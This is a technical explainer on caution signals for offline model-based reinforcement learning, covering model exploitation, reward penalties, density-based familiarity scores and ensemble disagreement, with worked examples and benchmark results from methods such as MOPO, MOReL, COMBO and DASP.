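# Data Density and Model Disagreement as Caution Signals for Planning Agents

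## Why an agent that plans from recorded data needs a caution signal

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect more numerical reward over time. Trial and error is expensive or dangerous in a hospital or on a public road. Offline reinforcement learning avoids it by having the agent learn only from a fixed set of recordings. One approach is to use the recordings to learn a model of how the world responds to actions, and then to plan inside that model. But a planner that searches hard for high reward tends to end up in situations where the model is unreliable. A caution signal is a number, computed for each situation and action, that should be high where the model's predictions are unreliable. Two common ways to compute it are to measure how familiar the situation is from the data and to measure how much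 several learned models disagree about what happens next.

### The offline setting

A state describes the situation at one moment, such as the joint angles and velocities of a walking robot. An action is what the agent does in that state, such as the torques it applies. The dataset is a list of transitions, each containing a state, the action taken, the reward received and the next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the policy that produced the recordings is usually called the behavior policy (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022, *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*). It may be a human driver, an old controller or a program that acts at random, and the agent often does not know which.

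The agent fits a dynamics model to the transitions, a function that predicts the next state from the current state and action. A world model is a dynamics model, usually trained on images or video, that predicts in a compressed internal (latent) representation. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *World Models* that other research communities extend the term to general-purpose simulators. Repeatedly feeding the model's prediction back in as the next input produces an imagined future, called a rollout. A rollout's predicted return is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ slightly below 1, so that a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t.

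The planner then searches for actions with the highest predicted return. Some planners search at every step, trying many action sequences in the model and executing the start of the best one before planning again. Others search beforehand by training a policy on imagined rollouts.

When an agent that can still interact with the world tries an action its model overrates, it gets a poor reward, and the new data correct the model. An agent that plans only from recorded data gets no such correction. In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) tested planning without a caution signal on simulated walking and hopping bodies, with datasets equivalent to a million steps of experience. At first the policy also improved in the true environment, reaching about the level of established methods that use no model. On three of the bodies, its true performance could then fall quickly after a few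 hundred more rounds of optimization inside the model. The model had not changed, so the decline came from the policy increasingly exploiting the model's errors.

### Model exploitation

In this failure, called model exploitation, a planner chooses actions because the model wrongly predicts high reward for them. It results from maximizing over imperfect predictions and doesn't require intent.

Suppose a planner compares ten plans that would each earn 100 points, using a model whose predicted returns are unbiased but have errors with a standard deviation of 20 points. The planner picks the plan with the highest prediction, which is likely to be a large overestimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) calculates the size of this effect for independent, normally distributed errors. When all the options are equally good, the estimate for the chosen one is too high by an average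 of 0.85 standard deviations with three options, 1.03 with four, and 1.54 with ten. The planner in this example therefore expects about 131 points on average but gets 100. With 1,000 plans, the average overestimate rises to about 3.2 standard deviations, and the planner expects about 165 points.

Ben-Haim (2019) gives the general proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The chosen option has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best option, and a true value no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the truly best option's, which averages zero. The effect shrinks when the true values are far apart, or when the errors rise and fall together, as they may for two plans that share most of their steps.

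In this example, the planner loses nothing by its choice because all ten plans are equally good. It does lose when the errors are larger for some plans than for others, which is normal for a model learned from recordings. Suppose five plans stay in situations the recordings cover well, each truly worth 100 points, with typical errors of 5 points. Five others leave those situations, each truly worth 70, with typical errors of 40. The highest estimate in the first group is about 106 points on average, and the highest in the second is about 116. The planner picks a 70-point plan in roughly 64 cases out of 100.

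*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a learned model exploitable if some pair of policies ranks in one order under the model and in the opposite order in the real environment. The paper proves that, when policies can vary continuously, every learned model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the real environment does or rates them all equal. This remains true even if only near-optimal policies are considered. However, the definition counts reversals too small to matter. For larger reversals, the paper derives a planning horizon within which they cannot occur. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model never misplaces more than 1% of the probability of the next state, then planning about 11 steps ahead rules out any reversal in which the two policies differ by more than one point in both the model and the environment. The same guarantee at 100 steps requires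 a model about a hundred times as accurate. The proofs cover only environments with finitely many states and actions, and the designer of a real system is not given an error bound like the 1% assumed here.

### Penalizing the reward

The standard remedy is to make the planner pay for doubt. In place of the reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, it maximizes

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) − λ·u(s,a)

where u(s,a) is the caution signal and λ is a weight that the designer chooses. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, introduced this form for offline planning with learned models. In the example above, let u equal the true size of each plan's error and subtract it from the predicted return. The second column below shows how often the planner still picks one of the five bad unfamiliar plans. The third column changes the example: the only unfamiliar plan is now an excellent one, truly worth 130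 points, again with an error of 40.

| Weight λ | Picks a bad unfamiliar plan (worth 70) | Picks the excellent unfamiliar plan (worth 130) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 73% |
| 1 | 18% | 39% |
| 2 | 2% | 13% |

The third column shows the drawback of conservatism. A conservative agent gives up predicted reward to avoid whatever the signal flags, and the signal flags the excellent plan just as it flags the bad ones.

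Kidambi and colleagues use a hard limit instead. Their method treats a state-action pair as known if u is below a threshold and as unknown otherwise. An imagined rollout that reaches an unknown pair moves to an artificial state called HALT, where it receives a large negative reward forever. A planner that searches over action sequences can get much the same effect by discarding every plan in which u exceeds the threshold. Yu and colleagues see an advantage in the softer version, since a policy may take a few uncertain steps and then return to known states. The hard limit rules out those steps even when they lead to a large reward.

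Both versions guarantee that the planner's adjusted estimate will not exceed the true return by much, provided that u is never smaller than the model's actual error. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this condition as having an "error oracle", and no working system has one. Yu and colleagues say that their practical u lacks theoretical guarantees, and they leave λ to be tuned, with a larger value if u understates the error and a smaller one if u overstates it.

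Whether the penalty helps depends mostly on the choice of u, and the results are mixed, as one would expect from an imperfect u. On a benchmark where 0 is random behavior and 100 is expert behavior, a simulated two-legged walker scored 44.6 with the penalty and 7.6 with the unpenalized method that MOPO builds on. With the same type of dataset on a one-legged hopper, the score was 23.7 with the penalty and 56.0 without, though the unpenalized runs varied enormously. More recently, *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) repeated a penalized set-up on a simulated four-legged robot. Without the penalty, the policy earned more imagined reward and visited more uncertain states. A larger λ narrowed the gap between imagined and simulator reward, but it also lowered the imagined reward. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026)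 states that a penalty built on badly estimated uncertainty often makes performance worse.

### Two candidates for the signal

A familiarity signal scores how common a state, or a state together with an action, is in the recordings. It may be a density, a visit count or a distance to the nearest recorded example, and it needs no prediction from the dynamics model. It is used because there is reason to trust a model near the data it was fitted to, but not where data are absent or very sparse, a region that researchers call out-of-distribution. A narrower variant uses a behavior prior, a model of which actions the behavior policy took in each state, to check only whether the proposed action is one of them. Prudencio and colleagues count staying close to the behavior policy among the simplest defenses. Yu and colleagues object that such a rule also keeps the agent from doing anything better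 than what the recordings contain, even where the model would have generalized correctly.

A disagreement signal instead measures how much the predictions of several dynamics models differ. The designer trains these models, called an ensemble, for the same task, each from a different random start or a different sample of the data, and gives them all the same state and action. Their predictions coincide where the data determine what happens next, because every model has to fit the same facts, and differ where the data leave the outcome open. Kidambi and colleagues build their known-unknown boundary this way, using four models. The method can pass an unfamiliar state that the models predict well, which a familiarity score cannot do, but it can also pass a state where all the models make the same mistake.

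### Uncertainty that data can and cannot remove

Both signals rely on the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge. Someone who has taken the bus to work only twice does not know how long the trip usually takes, but another month of trips will remove most of that uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself. After a year she knows the average very well, but the bus still arrives a few minutes early or late depending on the traffic lights, and further trips will not remove that uncertainty.

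A planner that must not exploit its model mainly needs to know about epistemic uncertainty, but published "uncertainty penalties" do not always measure it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the uncertainty term u in methods like MOPO as epistemic uncertainty, estimated by ensemble disagreement. In the MOPO paper itself, however, each model in the ensemble predicts a spread of possible next states, and u is the largest of those spreads. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) therefore classifies it as aleatoric uncertainty.

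Besides serving as a caution signal, epistemic uncertainty shows where new information would help. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) aims to repair the model rather than avoid its faults. People compare imagined rollouts and mark which look more physically plausible, and the method finetunes the model on those judgments. It concentrates the finetuning where epistemic uncertainty is high, because it would otherwise need a very large number of human judgments.

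### Three meanings of risk

The literature on these methods uses "risk" loosely. When Yu and colleagues write of balancing return against risk, they mean the errors of the dynamics model. In the same paper's discussion of social impact, the risk is that a self-driving car crashes and hurts people. A third sense lies between these two, and in practice a plan can be risky in one sense but not in another.

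In the narrowest sense, model error is the distance between the next state the model predicts for the robot and the state the robot actually reaches. Researchers can measure it by replaying an imagined action in the true environment or in a simulator standing in for it.

Lu and colleagues call a policy "exploitative" when the model significantly overestimates its return, which they measure separately from next-state error. A driving model may predict the swaying of roadside trees badly without misestimating return, since no reward depends on the trees. A walking model may get nearly every coordinate right but misjudge the foot's height by a centimeter, enough to wrongly predict that it clears a step. Overestimates can also come from the scorer rather than the dynamics. In *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), robots plan with a scorer learned from human preferences, and harder search lowered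 the true return on every task but one. With a perfect scorer, harder search kept or raised the return on every task except a hopping one. A caution signal based only on the dynamics would not be expected to detect errors in the scorer.

A plan can cause physical or other harm even when the model's predictions and the predicted return are both accurate. For example, if the reward counts only travel time, a planner can choose a route on which the model correctly predicts that the car will hit a cyclist. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) reports return and safety separately. When planning ten steps ahead, all its planners overestimated their return by nearly the same amount, between 2.05 and 2.19. But on one navigation task, one planner's safety violations came at a median of step 234 in an episode, while the others' medians were between steps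 154 and 179.

Whether familiarity or disagreement is the better signal depends on whether one wants to avoid next-state error, overestimated return, or harm. The comparison is fairly direct for next-state error, since one can replay the imagined steps and check which signal was high where the model was wrong. For overestimated return, the test has to include policies that a planner has already optimized against the model, because those are the ones that exploit its errors. Neither signal measures harm, so the designer has to account for it in the reward or impose a separate constraint.

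## Measuring how familiar a state or action is

A designer computing a familiarity signal must choose how to calculate the score and what to score: the state, the action given the state, the two together, or the state that the action leads to. The choice of what to score matters because the same action can look familiar under one "density" score and unfamiliar under another.

### Counts, densities, distances and gradients

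The simplest score is a visit count. The designer divides the states into cells and counts the recorded transitions in each one. Looking up a count takes almost no compute, and the result is easy to interpret: a count of three means the dynamics model had three examples from that cell to learn from. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If 17 numbers describe a walking robot's state and the designer divides each into ten bins, there are 10^17 cells. A million transitions leave nearly all of them empty, including many right next to a recorded state.

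A kernel density estimate has no cell borders. It places a small bump, usually a bell curve of width h, on each of the n recorded examples and averages the heights of all the bumps at the query point x:

p̂(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ K_h(x − xᵢ)

A small h makes the gaps between examples look empty, while a large h hides real gaps. In its basic form, the method also compares every query with every example, so a planner that checks 500 plans of 20 steps against a million examples needs ten billion comparisons per decision.

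The distance to the nearest recorded example needs no width h, and it still distinguishes near from far where a kernel estimate is practically zero. But it depends on the units. Recording one joint angle in degrees instead of radians multiplies its differences by 57, and that joint then dominates the distance. High dimensions are a problem here too. Suppose a million examples fill a cube evenly. In two dimensions, a smaller cube that contains one example on average has sides 0.1% as long as the full cube's. In 17 dimensions, its sides are 44% as long, so even the nearest example is not close. Real recordings usually lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions, which makes distances more useful than this calculation suggests. Planners that improve a plan by following gradients can use a smoothed version of the distance.

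Normalizing flows replace the stored examples with a neural network. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, describe the calculation. The network is an invertible function f that maps each example x to a point z = f(x), and training makes the mapped examples resemble draws from a simple distribution, usually a standard bell curve. The log density of x is then

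log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first term is the log density of the mapped point under the bell curve. The second measures how much f stretches space around x. Where f stretches space strongly, it spreads out examples that were close together, so the original density is high. Computing this second term takes a lot of computation for an arbitrary function, so designers build f from layers that copy half of the numbers unchanged and use them to compute how to scale and shift the other half. This reduces the second term to a simple sum.

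A model can also learn only the gradient of the log density, which points toward denser data. A common method adds random noise to recorded examples and trains a network to predict the direction back to the originals. If the recorded values of an action follow a bell curve with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1, the gradient at 0.5 is −(0.5 − 0.2)/0.1² = −30. Multiplying it by a step size of 0.005 moves the action from 0.5 to 0.35. The gradient does not show how dense the data are at either value, so a planner can use it to correct an action but not to apply a density threshold.

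| Method | Input | Output | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit count | The query's cell | Number of recorded examples | One lookup, but the number of cells explodes with dimension |
| Kernel density estimate | The query, all recorded examples and a width h | A density | A comparison with every example |
| Distance to nearest data | The query, all recorded examples and a distance measure | A distance | A comparison with every example, or fewer with a search index |
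| Normalizing flow | The query | A density, exact for the fitted model | Training a network, then one pass per query |
| Gradient of log density | The query | A direction toward denser data | Training a network, then one pass per query |

### State density and the behavior prior

The density of a state-action pair is a product of two factors:

p(s,a) = p(s) · π_β(a|s)

Here p(s) is how common the state is in the recordings, and π_β(a|s) is the behavior prior's probability for the action. A pair can therefore be rare because the state is rare or because the action is rare in that state.

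Suppose a driving log contains 100,000 transitions. Ten show a mattress in the lane, and the driver brakes in nine of them. Another 5,000 show an open highway, and the driver brakes hard in 50 of them.

| Situation and action | p(s) | Behavior prior | p(s,a) | Recorded examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mattress in the lane, brake | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.00009 | 9 |
| Open highway, brake hard | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 50 |

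A planner that requires a behavior prior of at least 0.1 accepts braking for the mattress and rejects hard braking on the open highway. A planner that requires a state density of at least 0.001 makes the opposite choice in both cases. Measured by joint density, hard braking on the highway is more than five times as familiar as braking for the mattress.

The high prior in the mattress case is a misleading guide to the dynamics model's reliability, because the model has only nine examples of what happens next. The prior is also uncertain, since nine out of ten is compatible with a true braking probability anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. The state density p(s), however, is the same for braking, swerving and accelerating once the mattress is in the lane, so it cannot help the planner choose among them. It can only steer earlier plans away from such states or signal that all predictions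 from them deserve less trust. Lyapunov density models account for the densities an agent will be able to maintain later.

When actions are continuous, the behavior prior needs its own density estimator. *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Jiang and Tan, 2025) describes two earlier methods that differ mainly in which estimator they use. SPOT uses a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each action into a short code and reconstructs it with the state as context. CPED uses a normalizing flow trained partly against a second network, which is trained to distinguish the flow's samples from real ones. Jiang and colleagues argue that such methods are too restrictive and generalize poorly in unfamiliar states.

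### Limiting the actions

Batch-Constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which Fujimoto, Meger and Precup introduced in 2019, uses the behavior prior to decide which actions the agent may consider. It trains a generative model of the recorded actions, samples several candidates for the current state, adjusts them slightly and takes the one with the highest estimated value. A version for discrete actions discards every action whose prior is below a set fraction of the most common action's prior. With a fraction of 0.3, it discards hard braking on the open highway, however good the predicted outcome.

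Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping (SPIBB), which Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes published the same year, uses counts of state-action pairs. If a pair has fewer recorded examples than a threshold, the new policy keeps the behavior policy's probability for that action. It gives the remaining probability to the highest-valued action that meets the threshold. With a threshold of 20, the agent can freely choose hard braking on the highway, which has 50 examples. Every action in the mattress state falls below the threshold, so the agent copies the recorded drivers exactly in that state. SPIBB responds to both factors of the joint density, while BCQ responds only to the prior. SPIBB's fallback is only as good as the behavior policy, and plain counts work only where states repeat.

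*Learning from Sparse Offline Datasets via Conservative Density Estimation* (Cen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) caps the density that the new policy may place on unfamiliar state-action pairs, which limits how often the policy may visit them. An action counts as unseen in a recorded state if it differs from every action recorded there by at least Δa in at least one component. This is a nearest-distance test for actions, and in practice the method applies it only at recorded states. Cen and colleagues report that the method kept high rewards on difficult tasks with only 1% of the recorded trajectories, where earlier methods failed.

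### Lowering values without computing a density

All of these methods need an explicit prior, count or distance. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, avoid that by comparing two sets of samples. Their method works on Q-values, where Q(s,a) estimates the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. In each round it fits Q to minimize

β · (average Q on model-generated pairs − average Q on recorded pairs) + ½ · (average squared error of Q)

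The squared error measures how far Q(s,a) is from the immediate reward plus the discounted Q-value of the next step. The other term lowers Q-values for state-action pairs that the policy reaches in model rollouts and raises them for pairs in the recordings. The two effects cancel for pairs that are equally common in both.

If every pair has its own entry in a table, the update has an exact solution. It equals the ordinary update minus a penalty:

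β · (ρ(s,a) − d(s,a)) / d_f(s,a)

Here ρ is the pair's frequency in model rollouts, d is its frequency in the recordings, and d_f is its frequency in a mixture of the two, with a fraction f from the recordings. If f = 0.5 and the same policy generates all the rollouts, a pair with ρ = 0.02 and d = 0.001 gets a penalty of 0.019β/0.0105, or about 1.8β, and a pair that never occurs in the recordings gets exactly 2β, however far it lies from them. In this idealized form, the penalty indicates whether the data support a pair but not how far an unsupported pair is from the data. In practice a neural network stores the Q-values, and any finer distinction depends on how the network generalizes.

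COMBO did best on tasks that the recordings did not directly demonstrate. In one, the data came from a simulated two-legged robot learning to run, and the researchers changed the rewards so that the agent had to make it jump. COMBO scored 5,309, against 4,017 for MOPO, 3,229 for MOReL and 741 for conservative Q-learning, a method that applies a similar push without a dynamics model. The best recorded episode scored 1,809. When the data showed a door being opened and the task was to close it, COMBO succeeded in 98.3% of trials and MOPO in 65.8%. COMBO's lead was much smaller when a four-legged robot had to run at an angle, where it scored 2,777 and MOReL scored 2,660. On D4RL, a standard collection of recorded datasets for simulated robots, COMBO had the best score in 9 of 12 locomotion settings. Its β and f were also chosen without trying any policy in the environment, as the offline setting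 requires.

### Recent methods that steer toward dense data

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CDSA*, use gradients to correct the actions of a policy that another algorithm has already trained. One network learns how log p(s,a) changes with the action, and another learns how it changes with the state. A state gradient is not something a robot can execute, so a third network, an inverse dynamics model, estimates which action would move the robot from s to the slightly more familiar state. The executed action is

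a = a₀ + K₁·g(s,a₀) + K₂·I(s, s + h(s,a₀))

where a₀ is the policy's original action, g and h are the two gradients, I is the inverse dynamics model, and the designer chooses K₁ and K₂. By the factorization above, g depends only on the behavior prior, because p(s) does not change with the action. The state gradient h reflects both factors. Liu and colleagues added the correction to two existing algorithms and report better average scores on D4RL, with success rates up by as much as 40.5% in maze navigation. The gains were largest in the simpler mazes.

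Density-Aware Safety Perception (DASP), the method of Jiang and colleagues, scores the next state by its log density, log p(s′), so it needs a dynamics prediction, unlike most familiarity signals. One variational model predicts s′ and estimates a lower bound on its log density. During training, the method adds noise to recorded states and rewards the policy for actions that lead back toward dense data. It also clips the density score at a threshold, because the aim is to have enough data nearby rather than to reach the most common state.

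DASP averaged 89.0 on 15 D4RL locomotion datasets, and the next best method, OSR-10, averaged 86.2. In the mazes its lead over the best competitor was negligible, at 68.6 against 68.5. Jiang and colleagues also used external forces to push the simulated robots into unfamiliar states. DASP had the higher score in seven of nine such tests, but it also lost a larger percentage of its normal score than OSR-10 in seven of nine. The evidence that DASP recovers better is therefore weaker than the evidence that it performs better overall. Varying the weight of the density term tests its effect more directly. On one dataset the score was 66.0 with a weight of 0.01, 70.4 with 0.1 and 51.6 with 100, so a moderate weight helped somewhat, but the score fell considerably when the density term dominated the reward.

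Kumar, Iba and colleagues (2026), in *PLUME*, score a whole predicted transition. Their planner controls a robot hand whose world model was trained in simulation. It samples many imagined trajectories and computes for each step an inverse-dynamics likelihood, p(a|s,s′), the probability of the action given the states before and after it. If the model imagines that a screwdriver turns while the fingers barely move, this likelihood should be low. The planner chooses the trajectory with the highest value of

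Σₜ γ^t · r̂ₜ · e^(ℓₜ/λ)

where r̂ₜ is the predicted reward, ℓₜ is the log of the likelihood, and λ here is a temperature that sets how strongly an implausible step shrinks the reward. Kumar and colleagues rescale rewards to between 0 and 1, because shrinking a negative reward would make an implausible step look better. The robot also stops if the average log likelihood of its plans falls below a threshold.

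This score is neither a state density nor a behavior prior, as Bayes' rule shows:

p(a|s,s′) = π_β(a|s) · p(s′|s,a) / p(s′|s)

The score rises when the action was common in that state and when the action makes the observed change more likely than the alternatives do. It does not depend on the state density p(s), so even a perfectly estimated score could be high in the mattress state. It could also be high for a transition that is improbable under every action, as long as the transition is least improbable under the chosen one.

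On the simulated screwdriver task, the hand avoided dropping or dislodging the tool in 81.3% of trials. That fell to 76.0% without the stopping rule and to 46.7% when Kumar and colleagues removed the likelihood from the planner. Most of the benefit therefore came from weighting the rewards. But the hand made less progress with the likelihood. The average remaining distance to the goal was 0.88 radians, compared with 0.48 without it. On the other three simulated tasks, the likelihood made little difference. Lifting a bucket, for example, succeeded in 71.3% of trials with it and 68.7% without.

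### When unfamiliar inputs get a high likelihood

These methods assume that an input with high density is familiar. Nalisnick and colleagues tested that assumption on images. They trained a normalizing flow on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. New photographs from CIFAR-10 averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers averaged 2.389, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the model rated the house numbers more likely by about 3,300 bits per image on average. A detector that rejects low-likelihood images would therefore tend to reject the familiar photographs before the house numbers.

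The same thing happened with a flow trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. The digits averaged 1.833 bits per dimension, compared with 2.958 for new clothing pictures. Two other types of generative model also showed the effect, and stopping the training earlier did not prevent it. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not give photographs the higher likelihood, so the effect did not occur in reverse.

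Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the stretching term in the flow's formula, because it raised the house numbers' score. But the problem remained when they trained a flow that stretches space equally everywhere. For such flows, they trace the difference in scores to the averages and variances of the two datasets and to the curvature of the model's density. An unfamiliar dataset with less variation can lie near the peak of the density even though no training example looks like it.

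A standard bell curve in many dimensions shows how this is possible. In 100 dimensions, typical samples lie about 10 units from the center. The density at the center is about e^50 times the density at those samples, yet almost no samples fall near the center. Even in 17 dimensions, the factor is about 5,000. A planner that only maximizes density could therefore head for an average pose that the robot almost never adopted in the recordings. DASP's clipping partly counters this. Nalisnick and colleagues used images and no planner, so their experiments do not show how often this happens with robot states.

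### The choice of coordinates

Better estimation would not fully solve the problem. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, assume a density model with no error at all and show that its rankings still depend on how the designer writes the data down. If an invertible function f changes the coordinates, the density becomes

p_new(f(x)) = p_old(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

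A region's density falls when the region is stretched and rises when it is compressed. Suppose a driving log has a density of 0.02 per meter at a gap of 5 meters to the car ahead, and 0.01 per meter at a gap of 50 meters, so the short gap is twice as dense. Recording the natural logarithm of the gap instead multiplies each density by the gap, giving 0.1 for the short gap and 0.5 for the long one. The long gap is now five times as dense, although the driving data are the same. Changing the units from meters to feet would not reverse the ranking, because it scales every density equally.

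Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, a change of coordinates can rank points by density in any order, or give them all the same density. With two or more dimensions, it can even swap the densities of a common point and an unusual one without changing the overall distribution. They acknowledge that designers rarely choose coordinates to defeat a detector, but their concern is that designers rarely consider the detector at all. A camera's pixel values, for instance, reflect how engineers tuned the sensor for other purposes.

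One alternative is to test for typicality instead of high density. The detector accepts a group of inputs if their average log density is close to the average for the training distribution, so it also rejects inputs whose density is unusually high. It therefore correctly rejects the bell curve's center. But *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) reports that the test failed with a flow trained on photographs of celebrities' faces. CIFAR-10 images had log densities closer to the training average than new photographs of faces did, so no threshold could reject the CIFAR-10 images and accept the faces. Le Lan and Dinh add that typicality also depends on coordinates, since it is calculated from the same density.

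Another reply is to compute the density over learned features, such as a world model's latent representation. This is useful in practice because the features may ignore irrelevant detail, like the texture of the road, and have far fewer dimensions than an image. But the density still depends on the coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh show that the same reversals can occur even when the features contain only the relevant information and each one has a clear meaning. Training the features to follow a standard bell curve doesn't help either, because the swap of two points leaves that curve unchanged. Features can also discard relevant information. If a wet road and a dry road map to the same point, a density over those features cannot assign the wet one a lower density.

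Le Lan and Dinh disagree with a concurrent paper that attributes the image results to badly estimated densities. That paper's argument assumes that familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, but they answer that even slight noise on the images makes the two distributions overlap. The two explanations are partly compatible, since a real density model can have both estimation errors and a poor choice of coordinates.

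The formula above does not apply to visit counts, because they measure the probability of a whole cell, which stays the same when the coordinates change. The counts do depend on how the designer chooses the cells. A ratio of two densities is also unaffected by a change of coordinates, because the stretching factor appears in both and cancels. However, the designer must specify a background distribution, which is in effect a guess about what unfamiliar inputs look like. COMBO's idealized penalty is such a ratio. Its background distribution comes from the policy's own model rollouts, so the guess changes as the policy reaches new states.

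## Measuring disagreement among learned models

The value of a disagreement signal depends on how the designer builds and trains the ensemble as well as on the data.

### Training an ensemble

In most ensembles, each member is a neural network that takes a state and an action and outputs two values for every number in the next state. One is a mean μ, its prediction, and the other is a standard deviation σ, its predicted noise. If the recorded value is s′, training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average of

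log σ + (s′ − μ)² / (2σ²)

The second term grows with the prediction error but shrinks as σ increases, and the first term stops σ from growing without limit. For a group of inputs that the network treats alike, the best σ² is the average squared error of its predictions. Predicted noise therefore includes real randomness and the network's failure to fit the recordings.

The designer trains each member separately, from different random initial weights. Kidambi and colleagues train their four members on the same recordings in different orders. *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl, 2024) describes the bootstrap ensemble, in which each member also gets its own sample of the recordings, drawn with replacement. Such a sample contains about 63% of the recorded transitions, some of them more than once. It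 has a 37% chance of missing a transition that occurs only once, but only about a 0.005% chance of missing all of ten similar ones. The members' training data therefore differs much more for rare situations than for common ones.

A very small model shows why the members agree in some places and not in others. Suppose each member predicts the speed that a car loses in one second as

a · brake + b · ice

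where "brake" is 1 when the driver brakes hard and "ice" is 1 on an icy road. All the recordings come from dry roads, where hard braking takes off 8 m/s each second. Training moves a to 8 in every member, because any other value causes errors on the recordings. But b is always multiplied by zero, so it has no effect on those errors, and training leaves it at its random starting value. If the three members start with b at −3, 0 and 2, they all predict a loss of 8 m/s on a dry road, but 5, 8 and 10 m/s on ice. The spread correctly shows that the recordings leave icy roads open. It does not show the right answer, which might be 1.5 m/s.

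The random starting values produce this spread. Real networks have many thousands of weights, and many different settings of those weights fit the same recordings about equally well, so different starts can lead to different predictions away from the data. Resampling alone would not produce the spread, because every bootstrap sample also contains only dry roads.

### Four formulas and a worked example

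Let μᵢ and σᵢ be the predictions of member i, N the number of members and μ̄ the average of their means.

| Signal | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Largest pairwise difference (MOReL) | maxᵢ,ⱼ ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖ | Disagreement |
| Variance of the means | (1/N) Σᵢ (μᵢ − μ̄)² | Disagreement |
| Total ensemble variance | (1/N) Σᵢ (σᵢ² + μᵢ²) − μ̄² | Disagreement plus predicted noise |
| Largest predicted noise (MOPO) | maxᵢ ‖σᵢ‖ | Predicted noise |

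The total ensemble variance equals the average of the σᵢ², which estimates the aleatoric part, plus the variance of the means, which estimates the epistemic part.

Suppose three models predict the gap to the vehicle ahead one second from now. Their training recordings contain thousands of examples of following a taxi, which often brakes without warning, and none of following a snowplow.

| | Following a taxi | Following a snowplow |
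|---|---|---|
| Predicted means (m) | 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 | 8, 10, 12 |
| Predicted noise (m) | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 |
| Largest pairwise difference (m) | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| Variance of the means, epistemic (m²) | 0.007 | 2.67 |
| Average noise variance, aleatoric (m²) | 4.01 | 0.26 |
| Total ensemble variance (m²) | 4.01 | 2.92 |
| Largest predicted noise (m) | 2.1 | 0.6 |

For the snowplow, the means differ from their average by −2, 0 and 2, so their variance is (4 + 0 + 4)/3 = 2.67. That is 91% of the total, compared with 0.2% for the taxi. Recording more trips behind snowplows would greatly reduce the total, but recording more behind taxis would hardly change it.

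The two disagreement formulas score the snowplow higher, and the other two score the taxi higher. Total variance includes the disagreement, but here the taxi's noise outweighs it. A planner that uses a formula that scores the taxi higher will be more cautious behind the taxi, where the models have plenty of data, than behind the snowplow, where they have little to predict from.

The designer must also choose which predictions to compare. The pairwise difference sums squared differences over every number in the state, so a quantity with large numerical values can dominate it, just as it can dominate a distance to the nearest data. In *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen and Wellman (2026) compare the models' predicted rewards instead. They report stronger results with reward differences than with next-state differences for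 agents that learn a bargaining game from recorded play. A reward difference ignores details that do not affect the reward, but it can also miss disagreement about the next state that affects only later rewards.

### What MOPO actually penalizes

MOPO trains an ensemble, but its practical penalty uses the largest σ that any member predicts and does not compare the members' mean predictions. If the three means for the snowplow were 10, 10 and 10 instead of 8, 10 and 12, the penalty would still be 0.6. Yu and colleagues wanted an estimate that covers both kinds of uncertainty, and they chose the largest σ over the average to be more conservative. The largest σ can reflect epistemic uncertainty indirectly, if at least one network happens to predict high noise away from the data. When they tried the average instead, the simulated jumping robot scored almost the same, 4,166 compared with 4,141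 for the largest σ.

MOPO's penalty is nevertheless often described as disagreement. Benechehab and colleagues write that MOPO relies on "disagreement metrics", though they later give the correct noise formula. Nguyen and Wellman credit their pairwise difference to a paper by Yu and colleagues, apparently MOPO, but MOReL, not MOPO, uses that formula.

Yu and colleagues did test a penalty based on actual disagreement, the largest distance between any ensemble member's mean prediction and the average of those means. They also tested a penalty based on the model's true error, which they took from the simulator and which no real system could compute. The table shows the average returns. The last two tasks are those from the COMBO comparison that the recordings did not directly demonstrate.

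| Penalty | Two-legged running | Two-legged walking | Two-legged jumping | Four-legged running at an angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted noise | 6,406 | 1,916 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Disagreement of the means | 6,449 | 1,924 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| No penalty | 6,409 | 1,421 | −981 | 19 |
| True model error | 6,984 | not available | 3,819 | not available |

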